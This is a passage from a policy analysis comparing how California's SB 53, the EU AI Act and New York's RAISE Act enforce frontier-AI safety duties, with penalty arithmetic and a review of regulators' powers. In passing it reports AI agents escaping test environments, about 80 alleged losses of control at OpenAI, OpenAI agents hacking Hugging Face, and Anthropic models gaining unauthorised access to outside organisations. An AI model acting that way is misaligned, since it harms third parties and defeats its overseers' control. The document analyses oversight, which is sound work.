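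One allegation closely resembles a claim under SB 53. Bonta writes that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. But internal policies are not necessarily part of the published framework, so failing to follow them would not by itself prove a violation of the Act. Bonta may also be able to use SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice that violates another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

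The choice of laws probably has a lot to do with what a court can order under each. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models, and give up profits from practices he considers dangerous. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes his argument that the same rule applies to a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". SB 53 does not impose such a general standard of care. A judge would have to decide what safeguards were "proper" for a kind of testing that hardly existed a few years ago.

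The suit also suggests that evidence for a case about GPT-5.3-Codex would be hard to collect. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, even the only official who can enforce SB 53 has had trouble finding out what happened inside the company.

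Bonta had tried negotiating with OpenAI before. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 it needed to satisfy him, as Attorney General, about a plan to restructure its business. He investigated for about a year and a half and held what he called extensive negotiations. Under the concessions announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California. Bonta secured these concessions through his review of the charity's assets, not under SB 53. Little more than a year later, he was accusing OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

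Other states have sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. Boone counted at least eight states whose suits allege that the chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice or encourages people to harm themselves or others. Those cases concern a product already on the market, whereas Bonta's is about what happened while OpenAI was developing and testing its models.

### How much is $1 million?

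For a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The maximum does not rise with company size, so the share falls to 0.01% at $10 billion in revenue and 0.002% at $50 billion.

The insurer AAI paid four infringement notices totaling 0.01% of a year's premiums on one type of home insurance. The SB 53 figure is also 0.01%, but it compares the maximum penalty a court could order for one violation with the revenue of the entire company and its affiliates. A developer with several violations could pay more, and one with a minor violation would presumably pay less. The maximum penalty would be a larger share of the revenue from a single model.

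A comparison with what the developer gains is more useful. Suppose that adding a promised safeguard would delay a release by two weeks, and that the company would lose $5 million in profit for each day of delay. By skipping the safeguard it gains $70 million. Let *G* be that gain, *q* the chance of a penalty, *n* the number of violations the court finds and *P* the penalty for each. The expected result is:

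*G* − *qnP*

Even if a penalty is certain (*q* = 1), a company that pays the maximum for one violation is still $69 million ahead. It would break even only if the court found 70 violations. In the earlier calculation about fees for no service, a bank that was caught had to refund the fees as well as pay the penalty. SB 53's penalty section does not require the developer to give up any of its gain.

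The sums are invented, and the calculation leaves out bad publicity, lost customers and other lawsuits, which might matter far more to a company than the penalty. But the result does not depend much on the exact figures. If a court treated each of the roughly 80 losses of control that Bonta alleges as a separate violation of SB 53, and ordered the maximum penalty each time, the total would be about $80 million. Under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, he is also seeking an order that would make OpenAI give up the profits and change how it tests its models, which could cost the company much more.

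## The EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act: supervision and binding commitments

California's Attorney General depends largely on subpoenas and lawsuits to learn what happened inside an AI company. The European Union and New York also each have a standing supervisor. The EU's supervisor is the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive). Through the office, the Commission can question developers, test their models and fine them without first going to court. New York's supervisor is a new office inside the state's financial regulator, under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

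### The duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires all developers of general-purpose AI models, which it calls "providers", to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that house it, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes help with chemical or biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control among these risks.

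These are broad conduct obligations. The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough, and its requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity is as open-ended as the standard in ASIC's case against FIIG.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, supplies some of the detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it must write a framework for assessing and reducing those risks, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, put the framework into practice and give the AI Office a copy. It must also send the Office a report on each of these models.

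The framework resembles the one SB 53 requires in California but has a different legal status. The EU's Code is voluntary, and the Act requires providers to deal with the risk rather than to follow the framework. A developer that fully follows a weak framework has kept its promise under SB 53, but the Commission could still find that it did too little. Conversely, a provider that replaces a promised test with a better one may have departed from its framework without breaching the Act.

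Signing the Code mainly changes how a provider proves that it complies with the Act. A signatory can point to the Code, while other providers have to show compliance in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Meta did not, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories "increased trust" and warn non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but signing does not give a provider immunity.

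### What the Commission can do

The first power, under Article 91, is to request documents and information. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and defines access broadly. Access can include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and anything else that the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's evidence about the model's autonomy in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the AI Office could run its own tests in such a dispute.

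The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider take particular measures, up to withdrawing a model from the market. Its provision on compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which contain general duties such as documentation, but omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. To request measures against a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it has to test first, which takes staff and time.

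The Commission can also fine a provider that has infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. For a provider with worldwide annual turnover *T*, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives a formula that can be written as:

maximum fine = the greater of €15 million and 0.03*T*

The percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failing to answer a request or refusing access to a model, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% maximum to those failures too.

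A provider with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. If it gained €70 million by skipping a safeguard, about the same as in the SB 53 example, doing so would be profitable only if the chance of a maximum fine were below about 12%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real deterrent is weaker, but it is still much stronger than California's.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission then decides on the fine itself, and a provider that disagrees can go to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. ASIC, by contrast, has to persuade a judge before a firm pays a civil penalty. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding of infringement.

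The procedure also gives providers less reason to prolong negotiations in the hope that the deadline for a fine will pass. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts that period, including an invitation to a "structured dialogue". If an infringement ended in January 2027 and the Commission invited the provider to a dialogue in January 2030, it would have until January 2035 to impose a fine. The outer limit is normally ten years.

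### A binding commitment and an Australian undertaking

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and "declare that there are no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can resolve an investigation by changing its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

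ASIC's enforceable undertakings are a close relative:

| Step | Article 93 commitment | ASIC enforceable undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A structured dialogue, before the Commission requests a measure | Under the policy Hayne examined, an investigation or surveillance and reason to believe there was a contravention |
| Who makes the offer | The provider | The firm, which bargains with ASIC over the wording |
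| Subject | Measures against a systemic risk | Whatever the two sides agree, including refunds, audits and payments |
| Admission of a breach | Not required | Not required; ANZ gave none in 2018, Netwealth did in 2026 |
| What makes it binding | A Commission decision | ASIC's acceptance |
| Effect on the case | The Commission may declare that there are no further grounds for action | Depends on the terms; ASIC sued Netwealth on the day it accepted the undertaking |
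| If the firm breaks it | The Commission can reopen closed proceedings | ASIC can ask a court to enforce it |

Neither instrument requires an admission, and the lack of one was a large part of Hayne's complaint about undertakings. That complaint has less force when the commitment addresses a future danger. If a laboratory's new model might help somebody attack a power grid, the AI Office needs a safeguard, and arguing about past fault would only delay it. The lack of an admission matters more after an attack involving the model.

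A commitment can also make a broad duty easier to enforce. Suppose a provider's agents have escaped from a test environment, and the provider promises to have an outside specialist check the isolation before every similar test. If it later runs such a test without the check, the Commission can prove this from the provider's records without debating what "adequate" means. But the promise binds only that provider. Its competitors would not know whether the original test environment had breached the Act, or whether they need a specialist too.

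The regulation on procedure lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the decision to close was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. The last ground is useful for AI models, because a safeguard that was sufficient for a model may fail once users connect that model to new tools.

### The AI Office's first four months

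The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, kept the August 2026 start but postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

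Until August the Office had relied on goodwill. In May a Commission spokesman, quoted by KFGO, said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes supervision in those months as "very cooperative".

The Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked selected developers of the most advanced models about protection against model theft (by people or by other AI systems), access for outside evaluators, what the developers did with the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI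 powers* (2026) notes that such requests are a preliminary step that may or may not lead to a formal investigation.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the security requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. That spares cooperative companies some paperwork. But the Act lets the Commission fine a provider for giving false or incomplete answers to a formal request, and answers in an informal conversation don't carry the same risk.

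In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. No formal proceedings, binding commitments or fines had become public by then.

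The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that this puts the laboratories' tests out of reach. There are at least two arguments against this reading. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a test that spills onto another company's servers has reached the real world, though nobody planned it. And if one of the models was already on sale, its provider had a continuing duty to deal with its risks. Neither argument is sure to succeed. A narrow exemption would fit the Act's purpose better, since a model can do serious damage before anyone sells it, but judges may hesitate to interpret the exemption narrowly when doing so could lead to a large fine.

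### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

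The amendments brought the RAISE Act close to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold for the main duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

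The larger difference is that the law creates a supervisor, an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, describes the power to make rules as the office's own. The office will also receive developers' reports and share enforcement with the Attorney General, with each responsible for certain obligations of large developers, according to Davis Polk. Private citizens cannot sue. New York has a more active supervisor than California, but its penalties are hardly more frightening. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech.

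Rulemaking could still matter a good deal. In California, the dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework has to wait for a lawsuit that the Attorney General may never bring. The New York office could ask OpenAI what the wording means before the next release, or possibly make a rule on how clearly every developer must state its conditions. Because the two states require the same framework, developers would probably change it once for both. Nobody has yet tested the limits of the office's rulemaking power.

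### Federal limits on state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to take control of AI regulation from the states. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' federal broadband funding.

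An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override it and a court can strike it down, for example because it conflicts with federal law or burdens interstate trade too heavily. The order therefore left both states' laws in place but gave developers a reason to expect a challenge. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, which probably makes it harder to pass a federal law that cancels state rules and replaces them with little.

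Under the RAISE Act, the DFS office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, so that a developer does not have to report the same event twice under different definitions.

### Talk first or decide early?

The best argument for dialogue is that nobody yet knows what good practice looks like. Developers only recently began running hundreds of autonomous agents at once, and a formal decision in 2026 on how to isolate them might set a standard that is obsolete by 2028. Christoph adds that substantive early commitments could show that the system works without years of litigation. A developer also has less reason to fight a safeguard if it can accept it without being labelled a lawbreaker.

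The AI Office is also small. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. A single contested case against a company with OpenAI's resources could occupy many of them. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

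Christoph also favours early use of the powers, though his preferred first step was routine requests to every signatory, before gaps in compliance "harden into accepted practice". He cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect. It imposed no fines in the first year, but Christoph believes that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw it act. He offers no measurements to support this, and the Commission team enforcing that law had more staff and years of experience with competition cases.

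Some developers have their own reason to want decisions from the Commission. Meta complained of legal uncertainty, which conversations between the AI Office and Meta's competitors will not relieve. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed the procedural regulation in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* for providing "much-needed legal certainty". The regulation clarifies how the Commission will reach a decision, but it does not settle what the duties require.

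Whether the Commission should use dialogue or a formal decision depends on the question. Dialogue suits a technical problem, such as how to isolate agents during a test, because the provider knows its own systems and the answer will keep changing. But dialogue cannot settle whether the Act covers testing at all, because even if OpenAI and Anthropic promised better isolation, another laboratory could still argue that its tests fall outside the Commission's authority. Settling that question needs a formal decision that a provider can challenge in the Court of Justice, and the summer's incidents offer strong facts on which to seek one.

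Article 93 makes it awkward for the Commission to accept binding commitments from the two companies while still seeking a ruling about the same tests, because it pairs such commitments with a declaration that there are no further grounds for action. The Commission could avoid this difficulty by requesting measures instead, but for a systemic risk it would first have to carry out an evaluation.
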